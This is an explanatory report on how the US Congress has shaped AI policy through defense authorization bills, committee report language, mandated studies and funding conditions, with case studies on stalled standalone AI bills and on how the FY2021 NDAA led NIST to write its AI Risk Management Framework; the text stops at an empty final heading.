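# How defense bills, committee reports, mandated studies and funding conditions have shaped US AI policy

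## What are these instruments, and how does an AI provision get into one?

The United States has few federal laws that deal only with artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has mostly legislated on AI inside larger bills, and it has also steered agencies through committee reports, mandated studies and conditions on funding. The main vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) says that most successful federal AI lawmaking since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened through the NDAA. Each NDAA is named for a fiscal year, which begins on October 1. The FY2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, has a title on AI and other emerging technologies, and more AI provisions appear elsewhere in its 1,259 pages. *The NDAA*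 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen. One bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, from government use. Another orders the Department of Defense (DoD) to set up a committee on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

The NDAA and government funding bills are must-pass bills, meaning lawmakers expect to pass them every year because failure would have serious consequences. A standalone bill covers one subject and has to get through both chambers on its own. A rider is a provision attached to a larger bill that is mainly about something else. An AI rider is usually a few paragraphs long, but riders can be large. In July 2026, for example, the House arranged to send its FY2027 defense bill to the Senate joined to the SAVE America Act, a voter identification measure (Lee, 2026,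 *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress funds programs in two steps, and different committees write the bills for each. An authorization creates or directs a program and may set a spending ceiling, but it provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency spend, usually for one fiscal year. The NDAA is an authorization. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the act gives no budget authority (the legal power to commit federal funds), but it has been a fairly reliable indicator of what Congress will later appropriate.

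The dollar figures in a spending bill appropriate money, while those in an NDAA do not. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft for fiscal 2027, opens with sums "appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated" and lists them by account, starting with $56,052,343,000 for Army personnel. In late 2025, when House and Senate negotiators settled on an NDAA total about $8 billion above the Pentagon's request, Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the appropriators would still have the final say.

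Congress works on the two kinds of bill in parallel, and either can fall behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft spending bill, describes a 3.6 percent military pay raise as consistent with an FY2027 NDAA that Congress had not yet passed. When appropriations are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running mostly at earlier funding levels. In fiscal 2025 the military operated under one for a full year for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated December 8 and not yet law, would extend stopgap funding to March 19, 2027.

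An AI office or program that exists only in an authorization may start with no money. For example, Basumallik and colleagues note that the FY2026 NDAA's provision for a committee on artificial general intelligence sets aside no staff or budget, so DoD has to find both from its existing resources.

### Four ways to give an agency an instruction

The first instrument is a provision in the text of the NDAA or another must-pass bill. Once the president signs the bill, or Congress overrides a veto, the provision is law like any other. For example, Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA requires DoD to tell the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to give its reasons. Many such provisions have a sunset, a date on which they end unless Congress renews them.

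Report language consists of instructions to agencies in the committee report or explanatory statement that accompanies a bill. It is not part of the bill's text, and the president does not sign it. A typical sentence begins "The committee directs the Secretary to". In one example, Senator Mark Kelly sponsored language telling DoD to survey its courses on electromagnetic spectrum operations and send Congress recommendations by the end of 2027, according to *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026), a notice from the Association of Old Crows, an electronic-warfare trade association. Agencies have practical reasons to comply even when the law does not require them to.

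A study mandate requires an agency, a commission or an outside body to investigate a question and report to Congress. Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA contains one for the committee on artificial general intelligence, which must report by January 31, 2027 on the likely path of advanced AI, the effects of using it in military operations, adversaries' progress and a policy for managing the risks. The law requires little else of the committee besides a meeting every three months, and the committee ends on December 31, 2027.

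Congress uses funding conditions to permit, forbid or delay the use of federal money depending on what an agency, a state or a contractor does. One in the FY2026 NDAA, unrelated to AI, withholds part of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gives the armed services committees unedited video of strikes on boats in the Caribbean, usvinews.tv reported. A bill that provides no money can contain a funding condition because Congress can use one law to restrict how money from another is spent.

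These categories overlap. A study mandate can appear in report language, as with Kelly's survey, or in statute, as with section 1535. A funding condition in a bill is also a provision, enforced through money. The labels are still useful because they draw attention to what an agency risks by doing nothing.

### The NDAA year

The cycle starts with the president's budget request, which is due in early February but often late. In 2026 it arrived on April 3. DoD also sends Congress its own proposals for new law. The House and Senate armed services committees then hold hearings and draft separate bills. A member, an official or an outside group that wants an AI provision has several chances to get it in, starting with the subcommittee text.

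Each committee has seven subcommittees. In the House, the one on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation handles most AI matters. Its chair produces a draft, called a mark or a print, covering the subcommittee's areas. The chair of the full committee adds a chairman's mark for subjects that cut across subcommittees, such as general defense policy and acquisition. A provision in one of these drafts goes into the bill unless opponents remove it by amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House committee's leaders released that year's drafts on May 26, and that every one contained both bill language, meant to become law, and "directive report language", meant for the committee's report.

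The next step is markup, the meeting at which committee members debate, amend and vote on the text. House subcommittees normally hold their own markups first, though they skipped them in 2026. Thornberry (2021), a former chairman of the House committee, says the full committee's session lasts twelve to twenty hours and is entirely open to the public. The Senate committee usually closes its markup because classified matters may come up. The House committee approved its FY2027 bill 44–12, and the Senate committee approved its version 18–9. Both filed their bills and reports on June 15.

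Other committees also get involved at markup. Suppose a member wants the defense bill to give a task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. Another House committee has jurisdiction over that subject and could hold up the bill by asking to review it. To prevent the delay, the House Armed Services Committee typically requires the member to get a letter from the other committee's chair waiving that right before offering the amendment. It applies the same rule to drafts by its own leaders. By declining to sign, the chair of a committee with no formal part in the defense bill can thus stop an AI provision before anyone has debated it.

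Any House member may file amendments, but the Rules Committee decides which ones the House will consider. Its resolution for the FY2027 bill allowed 320. Debating that many one at a time would take too long, so managers group amendments that have drawn little opposition and offer them "en bloc", for a single vote. The Senate does something similar by agreement among its members. Roll Call (2025) reported that in October 2025 senators agreed to vote separately on 17 amendments to the FY2026 bill. They approved 48 less controversial ones together in a "manager's package" by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, and then passed the bill 77–20. The sponsor of a modest AI provision usually aims to get it into one of these packages.

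The NDAA can be hard to pass, even though Congress has enacted a defense authorization for 65 consecutive fiscal years, through FY2026. The FY2027 bill had trouble in both chambers, largely because most Democrats objected to the war in Iran. The House rejected the first resolution to bring it up, 198–224, adopted a second, 214–211, and passed the bill on July 22, 216–212. The Senate voted 50–46 on July 14 in favor of a motion to limit debate on taking up the committee's bill, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed.

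Both chambers must approve identical text, so they have to reconcile their two versions. Traditionally, a conference committee does this. Its members come mainly from the armed services committees, and others join for matters in their own committees' jurisdiction. The chambers can also trade drafts without a formal conference. In either case, a few people settle much of the text. For FY2026 they were the "Big Four", the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Policy Bill Talks Heat Up in Congress* (2025) names them as Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith and Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed. During these negotiations, a provision that passed one chamber may be kept, narrowed or dropped, and one that passed neither may be added.

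The negotiators publish the final text with a joint explanatory statement, in which they explain the text and give agencies further directions. The Association of American Universities' summary, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, notes that the FY2026 text and statement came out together. The armed services committees released that text, 3,086 pages in draft format, late on Sunday, December 7, 2025 (McKenzie, 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*). The House adopted it on December 10 and the Senate on December 17 (Everstine, *Senate Sends NDAA To Trump's Desk*). When the negotiators file a formal conference report, members can debate but not amend it.

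Defense authorizations often become law in December. Since fiscal 1977 they have been enacted an average of 45 days into the fiscal year they cover. The FY2027 bill took longer. In mid-October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a House-passed bill with a Senate committee's bill, and negotiations continued in early December. At that point, no AI provision in either version had legal force.

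### One instruction in four forms

Much depends on the choice of instrument. Suppose a member of Congress wants to tell DoD to assess the AI models it uses. The member's staff could write that instruction in any of four ways.

| Form | Invented wording | Whom it binds | How it could lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision in statute | "By June 1, 2028, the Secretary of Defense shall assess each AI model that the Department uses." | The Secretary, by law | A sunset date arrives, or Congress repeals the provision |
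| Report language | "The committee directs the Secretary to assess the AI models that the Department uses and to brief the committee by June 1, 2028." | The Secretary in practice, though the sentence is not in the law | DoD gives the briefing, negotiators countermand the direction, or later committees do not repeat it |
| Study mandate | "The Secretary shall commission an outside study of how the Department assesses its AI models and send it to Congress by June 1, 2028." | The Secretary, who must obtain and deliver a study | Congress receives the study |
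| Funding condition | "The Secretary may spend no more than 75 percent of fiscal 2028 funds for new AI models before certifying that the Department has assessed those in use." | Officials who want to spend the remaining 25 percent | The Secretary certifies, or the fiscal year ends |

Even the statutory version, which looks the firmest, leaves DoD to decide what counts as an assessment and what counts as a model in use. Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA, the nearest real counterpart, also leaves gaps. It gives a DoD team until June 1, 2027 to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and gives the department until January 1, 2028 to use it to assess its "major" systems. A major system has at least 500 users in the department each year and is not confined to research or testing, so a powerful model with 40 users would not have to be assessed. Basumallik and colleagues object that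 some of the most consequential systems may be of this kind. They also point out that Congress set no minimum level of performance. The team ends on December 31, 2030, and another office would have to take over any later assessments.

The same sentence needs few changes to become report language, but it no longer has to win a place in the final bill. The Association of Old Crows noted that Kelly's survey did not need to survive the conference because the direction was in both chambers' versions. A direction in only one committee's report is more exposed, because the negotiators can set it aside in their joint statement. The next year's committee, with other members or other interests, may also not repeat the request.

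The study mandate instead requires DoD to provide information. DoD could comply in full by delivering a punctual and candid study which found that it had assessed none of its models. Any further action would depend on who reads the study.

The funding condition pressures officials to act promptly only if they want the money. If DoD has no plans to buy new models that year, it can leave the restricted quarter of the funds unspent and assess nothing. The condition also tends to expire with the funds it applies to. A continuing resolution usually extends the previous year's conditions along with the money. Otherwise Congress has to write them again, as it often does. For example, Section 215 of the FY2026 NDAA, which is on AAU's list, extends the previous year's limit on funding basic research with people who receive support from certain listed institutions.

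Drafters can combine these forms. For example, they might put the duty to assess in statute, hold back some money until DoD complies, and use the committee report to describe what a good assessment contains.

### What "low-visibility" means

Policy made in these ways is low-visibility but not secret. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page has the subcommittee texts, the chairman's mark, video of the markup and running lists of amendments. But Congress seldom debates or votes on an AI provision separately, and the press seldom reports on it. In October 2025, one voice vote covered 48 Senate amendments. Two months later, House members had three days with the final text before they voted on all of it at once.

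Proposals that fail can be harder to see than those that pass, since they may not appear in any published version of a bill. In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor exclusive, revealed one such attempt. The defense bill had already been in the news all summer because of fights over Iran and voter identification.

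## Why have standalone AI bills stalled while provisions in larger bills passed?

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills that mention artificial intelligence since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and nearly half of those were AI provisions in defense authorization or appropriations laws. AI bills may not do much worse than bills in general. Roughly 3 percent of all bills introduced from 2009 through 2018 became law, according to congressional records used in *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024). It is harder to explain why nearly every bill that would regulate AI companies has failed, while more than a hundred AI provisions, most of them instructions to agencies, have passed inside the NDAA.

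### What the counts include

The totals depend on what each source treats as one law. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts legislation containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". It found 171 such bills in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024, for a total of 392 in the 118th Congress. Only four passed both chambers in 2024. The report counts an NDAA once, however many AI sections it has, and according to a footnote, this method may undercount laws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also counts each omnibus bill once but uses a different database. Its total is slightly lower than the previous edition's, even though it covers an extra year.

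The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* uses a database in which each entry is either a whole law or a distinct AI portion of a longer one, such as a section or title. By that count, Congress enacted 147 pieces of AI legislation in a little over five years. About three-quarters came from NDAAs, and the other 36 came from 19 different laws.

| Source | Period | What counts as one | Result |
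|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | 2017 to May 2025 | A bill that includes the term "artificial intelligence" | Hundreds introduced, fewer than 30 enacted |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 2016 to 2024 | A bill with that phrase; an NDAA counts once | 27 enacted |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2016 to 2025 | An enacted AI-related bill; an omnibus counts once | 25 enacted |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | January 2020 to March 2025 | A whole AI law, or each distinct AI part of a larger law | 147 enacted, 111 of them from NDAAs |

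Counts of bills introduced vary just as much. An earlier Stanford edition, cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), counted 88 bills in 2022, the second year of the 117th Congress, and 181 in 2023, ten more than Stanford later gave for 2023. Trackers that choose bills by subject give much lower counts. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* had over 150 for the whole 118th Congress, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School. For the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, the law firm Mintz counted 13 by late February in *Senate Passes AI Deepfake Bill, as Congress Considers AI Legislation* (2025), and a tally in the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* had 22 by mid-June. The Congressional Research Service's figure includes the 116th Congress (2019–20) but does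 not give a separate count for it.

Counting riders raises the number of AI enactments about fivefold, but the amount of regulation by much less. The Emerging Technology Observatory sorted the 147 enactments by what they do. Most commission studies, call for assessments, support research or training, bring people together, or order an agency to write more policy. For instance, one section of the FY2023 NDAA gave the Director of National Intelligence a year to draft a "potential policy" on AI tools that need no programming. Very few enactments set performance requirements for AI systems or create new institutions.

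This complicates comparing riders with standalone bills, because they tend to differ in content as well as in how they move through Congress. A request for an agency plan would probably face little opposition even as a standalone bill, while a licensing system for AI companies would be contentious in any bill.

### Where the stalled bills stopped

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the oldest of these bills, in 2019. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, to require companies to assess the effects of automated systems they use for important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and loans. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. No committee voted on any of the first three versions, even though the sponsors' party controlled at least one chamber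 in each of those Congresses.

The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in 2023, got further. It would permanently establish in law the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. It would place no requirements on AI companies, and the American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker* lists it under "Enabling AI Use". The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee both approved the bill in 2024, but neither chamber voted on it before the 118th Congress ended. Its House sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

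Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2023 that companies building advanced general-purpose AI should need a license from an independent oversight body. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) names their framework as one of the two most notable and restrictive plans before Congress. It stalled early because it remained an outline. That December, Hawley asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a related bill, which would have denied AI companies the legal immunity that online platforms have for what their users post. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection blocks such a request. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a different measure centered on government testing of advanced models.

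The main bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, came late in the 119th Congress. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes two from the same week. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and voluntary reporting of safety incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI had just accepted responsibility for a security incident involving one of its AI agents and the company Hugging Face. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI systems that far exceed human ability or have listed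 "precursor" traits.

None of these three bills had become law by early December. Their sponsors had introduced them only a few months before the end of the Congress, with an election in between, and bills that have not passed by then have to start over in the next Congress. The Algorithmic Accountability Act's sponsors had failed to pass it in seven years.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and other exceptions

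The most important standalone AI bill to become law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. As of August 2026, it was the only enacted bill in the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

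The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously in February 2025. Because no senator objected, it took almost no Senate floor time. Mintz noted that none of the Congress's other AI bills had advanced by then. The House passed the bill in April by 409 to 2. Its lead sponsor, Cruz, chaired the committee responsible for it, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and large platforms such as Meta endorsed it.

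The act's subject also helped it pass, because lawmakers broadly agreed on it. The act targets a specific abuse with sympathetic victims, and few people wanted to defend the conduct in public. Much of it is not about AI, since it covers real images as well as fakes. Stanford HAI counted 25 states that already had laws against intimate deepfakes of anyone, and five more with laws protecting only minors.

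The NO FAKES Act also deals with deepfakes and has sponsors in both parties. It would make companies and individuals liable for hosting or distributing unauthorized replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (2025) credited it with broad appeal, from bullied children to musicians. Despite this support, the Senate Judiciary Committee, which held a hearing on deepfakes in May 2025, had not scheduled a vote on the bill by the end of July. The bill covers a much wider range of speech than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so more people have reason to object to it.

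The TAKE IT DOWN Act also shows that a larger bill is not always the safer route. The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024, and leaders then added it to a year-end spending package. When that package collapsed, they reduced it to essentials and dropped the act. The act became law only after its sponsors went back to pursuing it as a standalone bill.

Congress has passed a few other AI bills separately, but they require much less. The IOGAN Act of 2020 directs the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting manipulated media. The AI Training Act of 2022 provides AI training for federal employees who buy technology. Either could easily have been a section of an NDAA.

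### Which explanations hold up?

Senate leaders tend to blame a shortage of time. In December 2026, Majority Leader John Thune defended a plan to combine several bills by saying that the Senate could have taken up some of them separately earlier, "but we are out of time" (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). If one senator objects to a bill, bringing it to a vote can take days, and leaders are more willing to spend those days on a defense bill than on a research program. This explanation fits the CREATE AI Act well, since two committees had approved it and it died waiting for a floor vote, but it explains little about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which never left committee.

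The Senate's 60-vote threshold explains less than it might seem. Like most legislation, the NDAA also needs 60 votes to overcome determined opposition, and AI regulation has stalled in the House too, which has no such rule. The threshold matters mainly because it forces sponsors to find support in both parties, which the NDAA usually has for reasons unrelated to AI.

Split committee jurisdiction hinders broad AI bills. AI issues fall under more than two dozen congressional committees, according to the Federal Bar Association. Leaders in both chambers tried to work around this in the 118th Congress. A bipartisan group of senators held nine forums with outside experts and published a policy roadmap in May 2024. A 24-member House task force followed in December with 89 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service. But neither group could send a bill to the floor, so every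 proposal still had to go through the regular committees. The NDAA offers a shortcut because a waiver letter from a committee's chair takes much less work than a markup. Split jurisdiction cannot have stopped the CREATE AI Act, however, because the relevant committee in each chamber had already approved it.

Disagreement over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has become more important as states have passed more AI laws. State legislatures passed fewer than ten in 2020 and 150 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Companies now have more reason to want a single federal rule, and states have more reason to oppose one because more state laws would be overridden. A senator may support a federal safety standard but oppose the attached preemption clause, or the reverse. This helps explain why broad bills have struggled since 2025, but it cannot be the main reason the Algorithmic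 Accountability Act failed in 2019, when there were hardly any state AI laws to override.

The push to preempt state AI laws also shows how little a must-pass or fast-moving bill can help a contested proposal. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a major spending bill. Supporters then failed to get preemption into the FY2026 NDAA.

The effect of lobbying is hard to measure. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 13 percent in the 115th Congress to 37 percent in the 119th, while government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent and universities' from 26 to 15 percent. These figures are some evidence of access, but they do not show that a company stopped a particular bill. Committees might also reasonably want to hear more from industry as it does more of the leading research. Companies and other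 opponents of broad regulation argue that firms already regulate themselves and that new rules would help China catch up, and many members accept this argument. The TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests that industry support makes passage easier, but it is only one case.

Attaching a provision to a large bill helps most when few members care about the provision either way. A member who would not use political capital on a standalone AI procurement bill can vote for an NDAA that contains the same provision, and voters will judge the vote as one on defense. A member with mild doubts about the provision has little reason to vote against a bill that also covers military pay. Sponsors also avoid the need to win a separate vote. But the advantage shrinks when a provision attracts a determined opponent, because negotiators can avoid a dispute by dropping it.

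Congress does not agree on what AI law should do, and this underlies several of these explanations. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* names lack of consensus as the main reason that comprehensive legislation was unlikely. In July 2025, Axios doubted that one bill which had cleared committee the year before would get a floor vote, because federal policy had shifted from caution toward acceleration. Sponsors can still win support for a study or a pilot program, since people who disagree about regulation may all want the information. Floor time then probably decides whether modest bills such as the CREATE AI Act pass, while disagreement stops the ambitious ones long before they need floor time.

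### Do packages escape scrutiny?

Critics object that this way of legislating lets Congress make AI policy that hardly anyone reads. The FY2025 NDAA ran to more than 300,000 words, by the Emerging Technology Observatory's estimate, and members had to accept or reject it whole. Much of the drafting is also private. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee closed its full markup, as did six of its seven subcommittees, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 2026 the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line Republicans, also objected, calling the Senate's planned year-end package a "Mega-Omnibus" and urging colleagues not to "rubber-stamp" it, Rosenberg reported.

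Defenders reply that specialists have read the text even if most members have not. Committee staff draft and check the provisions, and other committees review those in their areas before agreeing to include them. The House committee released its FY2027 drafts nine days before its markup and then debated the bill for 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). Thune defended the December package similarly, describing its parts as bills that committees in both chambers had already agreed on across party lines.

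The reply is persuasive for a provision that starts in a published committee draft. Anyone interested in an AI section of the House bill had about eight weeks to find it between the release of the drafts and the final House vote. The reply is much less persuasive for a provision that first appears in the negotiators' text, which members may have only days to read. The September 2026 attempt to add an AI antitrust exemption shows this risk, since the public learned of it from a news report. Even with more time for review, armed services staff, who know defense well, are less likely to know how an AI provision will affect a civilian agency or a private company.

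Standalone bills do not always get closer attention. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act twice, both times without a recorded vote. But a separate bill has a name and a short public text, which makes it easier for outside critics to find and attack. Civil liberties groups had months to make their case against this one, warning that its 48-hour rule would lead platforms to take down lawful material, but the bill still passed.

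### The FY2027 defense bill as a stress test

AI provisions in a larger bill depend on that bill passing, and the FY2027 NDAA has had more trouble than most of its predecessors. Senate Democrats blocked it in July 2026 for reasons unrelated to its AI provisions. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said the bill could not become "a permission slip" for the war in Iran, according to Lee.

In the House, some Republicans rebelled over the plan to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill, to the NDAA, even though they wanted the voting bill to pass. One called the plan a "procedural head fake" because the Senate could separate the two. President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the voting bill reached him. The House finally passed the NDAA 216–212, mostly along party lines, without the broad bipartisan majority it usually receives.

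By December the NDAA itself needed a larger bill to carry it. Government funding was due to run out on December 11. On December 3 Thune filed a motion on a shell bill, a bill whose text the Senate would replace. It could carry a stopgap funding measure, the NDAA and a five-year farm bill. Thune said the NDAA had come together well enough to pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on." *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) also reported growing Republican interest in a Democratic compromise on Iran, which would fund the replenishment of the military's munitions but block money for offensive operations against Iran. A version led by Senator Tammy Duckworth would lift that block if Congress approved the operations. The White House had not said whether it would accept the plan.

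The two chambers then took different approaches. The Senate called off a first procedural vote scheduled for Monday, December 7. House Republican leaders wanted to pass a stopgap by itself that week and perhaps take up a second package containing the NDAA and the farm bill the following week, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026).

The farm bill added its own disputes. Its negotiators had agreed to delay until fiscal 2030 a requirement that states share the cost of food aid. Democrats had demanded the delay, and some House Republicans opposed it. As of December 8, the farm bill was complicating the funding talks, and there was still no bill to attach it to (Cameron, 2026, *Farm bill complicates efforts to avert government shutdown*). Negotiators were close to a deal on the NDAA, but Congress had not passed a final version.

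Both plans carried risk for AI provisions in the defense bill. Under the Senate's plan, a provision could fail because of disputes over food aid, gasoline rules or Iran. The House's plan removed some of those dangers but would probably require a second round of Senate floor time, which Thune said the Senate did not have. Sponsors had chosen the NDAA because it normally passes, and they could do little about either risk.

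The NDAA and the standalone AI bills will expire if they have not passed by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins and Democrats are due to take control of the House. If the NDAA expires, its AI provisions will have to go into a new bill.

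## How did a defense bill lead NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework?

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 never got out of committee as a standalone bill, but Congress enacted it as Division E of the FY2021 NDAA less than ten months after it was introduced. One section required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. NIST cannot make anyone follow it, but some state legislators have since given companies legal reasons to do so.

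### How the bill got into the NDAA

In May 2019, Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman introduced S. 1558, the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), an early attempt to give NIST work on AI. The bill would have provided $40 million a year for NIST to identify metrics for evaluating AI algorithms and training data, according to a summary by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and did not advance further, according to LegiScan's *AI–IA Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019). A second version from Heinrich, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, was written as an amendment to the FY2020 defense bill, but the proposal did not become law that year either.

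Representatives Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the chairwoman and senior Republican of the House Science Committee, introduced their own bill, H.R. 6216, on March 12, 2020. McLaughlin's *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership* (2020) described it as a five-year bill of nearly $6.5 billion and Congress's most ambitious attempt so far to advance AI. The committee's page *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) names Amazon Web Services and the software trade group BSA among its endorsers. The bill eventually had 17 sponsors, 11 Democrats and 6 Republicans, but LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists it as having died in committee.

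That was Johnson's own committee, so hostility from the chair cannot explain why the bill died. Its sponsors probably stopped needing a separate bill. Representative Kendra Horn, who sat on both the Science and Armed Services committees, offered a version of it as an amendment when Armed Services marked up the defense bill in July 2020. The amendment packet from the House Armed Services Committee (2020) lists it in an en bloc package of 53 items, described only as "Establishes a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative." Other items in the package were requests for briefings on supercavitating ammunition and on vaccines against botulinum and plague.

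The House passed the defense bill on July 21, 295–125. During the floor debate, members added an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020). The Initiative still had to get through conference. In August, AIwire (2020) expected that if it did, it would resemble the National Quantum Initiative, which several science agencies run together.

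It did survive, and the final text also drew on a Senate bill. Tiedrich, Farchadi and Lauber (2021), in *AI Update*, trace the NIST provisions partly to S. 3891, the Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved that bill in July 2020, according to BillTrack50. When the House adopted the conference report in December, a House Science Committee statement (2020) quoted Johnson and Lucas thanking Senate Commerce, the two armed services committees and "many other Committees" for their contributions.

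President Trump vetoed the NDAA for reasons unrelated to the Initiative. The House overrode the veto 322–87 on December 28, and the Senate followed 81–13 on January 1. The main federal statute on civilian AI policy therefore became law without a president's signature, as part of a bill that Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) puts at 4,517 pages.

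### What the text gained and lost

Section 301(b) of H.R. 6216 already contained the framework mandate, and section 5301 of the NDAA is the enacted version. The table compares the bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), with the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021).

| Subject | H.R. 6216 as introduced | Section 5301 as enacted |
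|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the framework | Two years after enactment | The same |
| Which risks | Risks "to" AI systems | Risks "from" AI systems |
| Stages covered | Assessing systems and mitigating risks | Also developing trustworthy systems |
| Practical help | Implementation steps and case studies by sector | Case studies |
| International standards | Align "to the fullest extent possible" | Align "as appropriate" |
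| What the framework may not require | Specific solutions, products or services | Specific products or services |
| NIST research on measurement and best practices | Required | Permitted |
| Testing for bias | No separate duty | NIST must support standards for it |
| Money authorized, fiscal 2021–25 | $390.7 million | The same |

Changing "to" to "from" gave the provision a different literal meaning. Read literally, the bill called for ways to reduce threats to AI systems, such as an attacker tampering with a model. The law calls for ways to reduce the harm that AI systems may do, which is what most people mean by AI risk. The sponsors may have meant that from the start, since their bill also listed safety, fairness and bias among the things to define.

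The drafters loosened other provisions. NIST would have had to support research on measuring AI systems, but the final text only allows it to. They loosened the National Science Foundation's requirements the most. H.R. 6216 would have made the foundation require an ethics statement with every funding proposal and consider it when deciding what to fund. The enacted Division E only requires the foundation to report to Congress on options for requiring such statements.

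Passing the AI bill as part of a defense bill also changed some of its text. The original bill's definition of an agency head excluded the head of DoD, but the law's definition does not. The law also replaced one of the Initiative's purposes, maximizing the benefits of AI "for all American people", with coordinating AI research across civilian agencies, DoD and the intelligence agencies. New clauses keep the Initiative out of intelligence operations. These changes had little effect on the framework mandate, and the law kept most of what the sponsors had written about NIST.

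The final law gave NIST's AI duties a more durable basis than H.R. 6216 would have. The bill would have assigned them as part of the Initiative, but the law writes them into NIST's founding statute as a new section 22A, which the U.S. Code (2020) places at section 278h–1 of title 15. The negotiators gave the Initiative a ten-year sunset, which falls on January 1, 2031. Section 22A has no sunset of its own, so NIST's duty to keep the framework up to date should outlast the program that produced it.

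### What NIST had to produce

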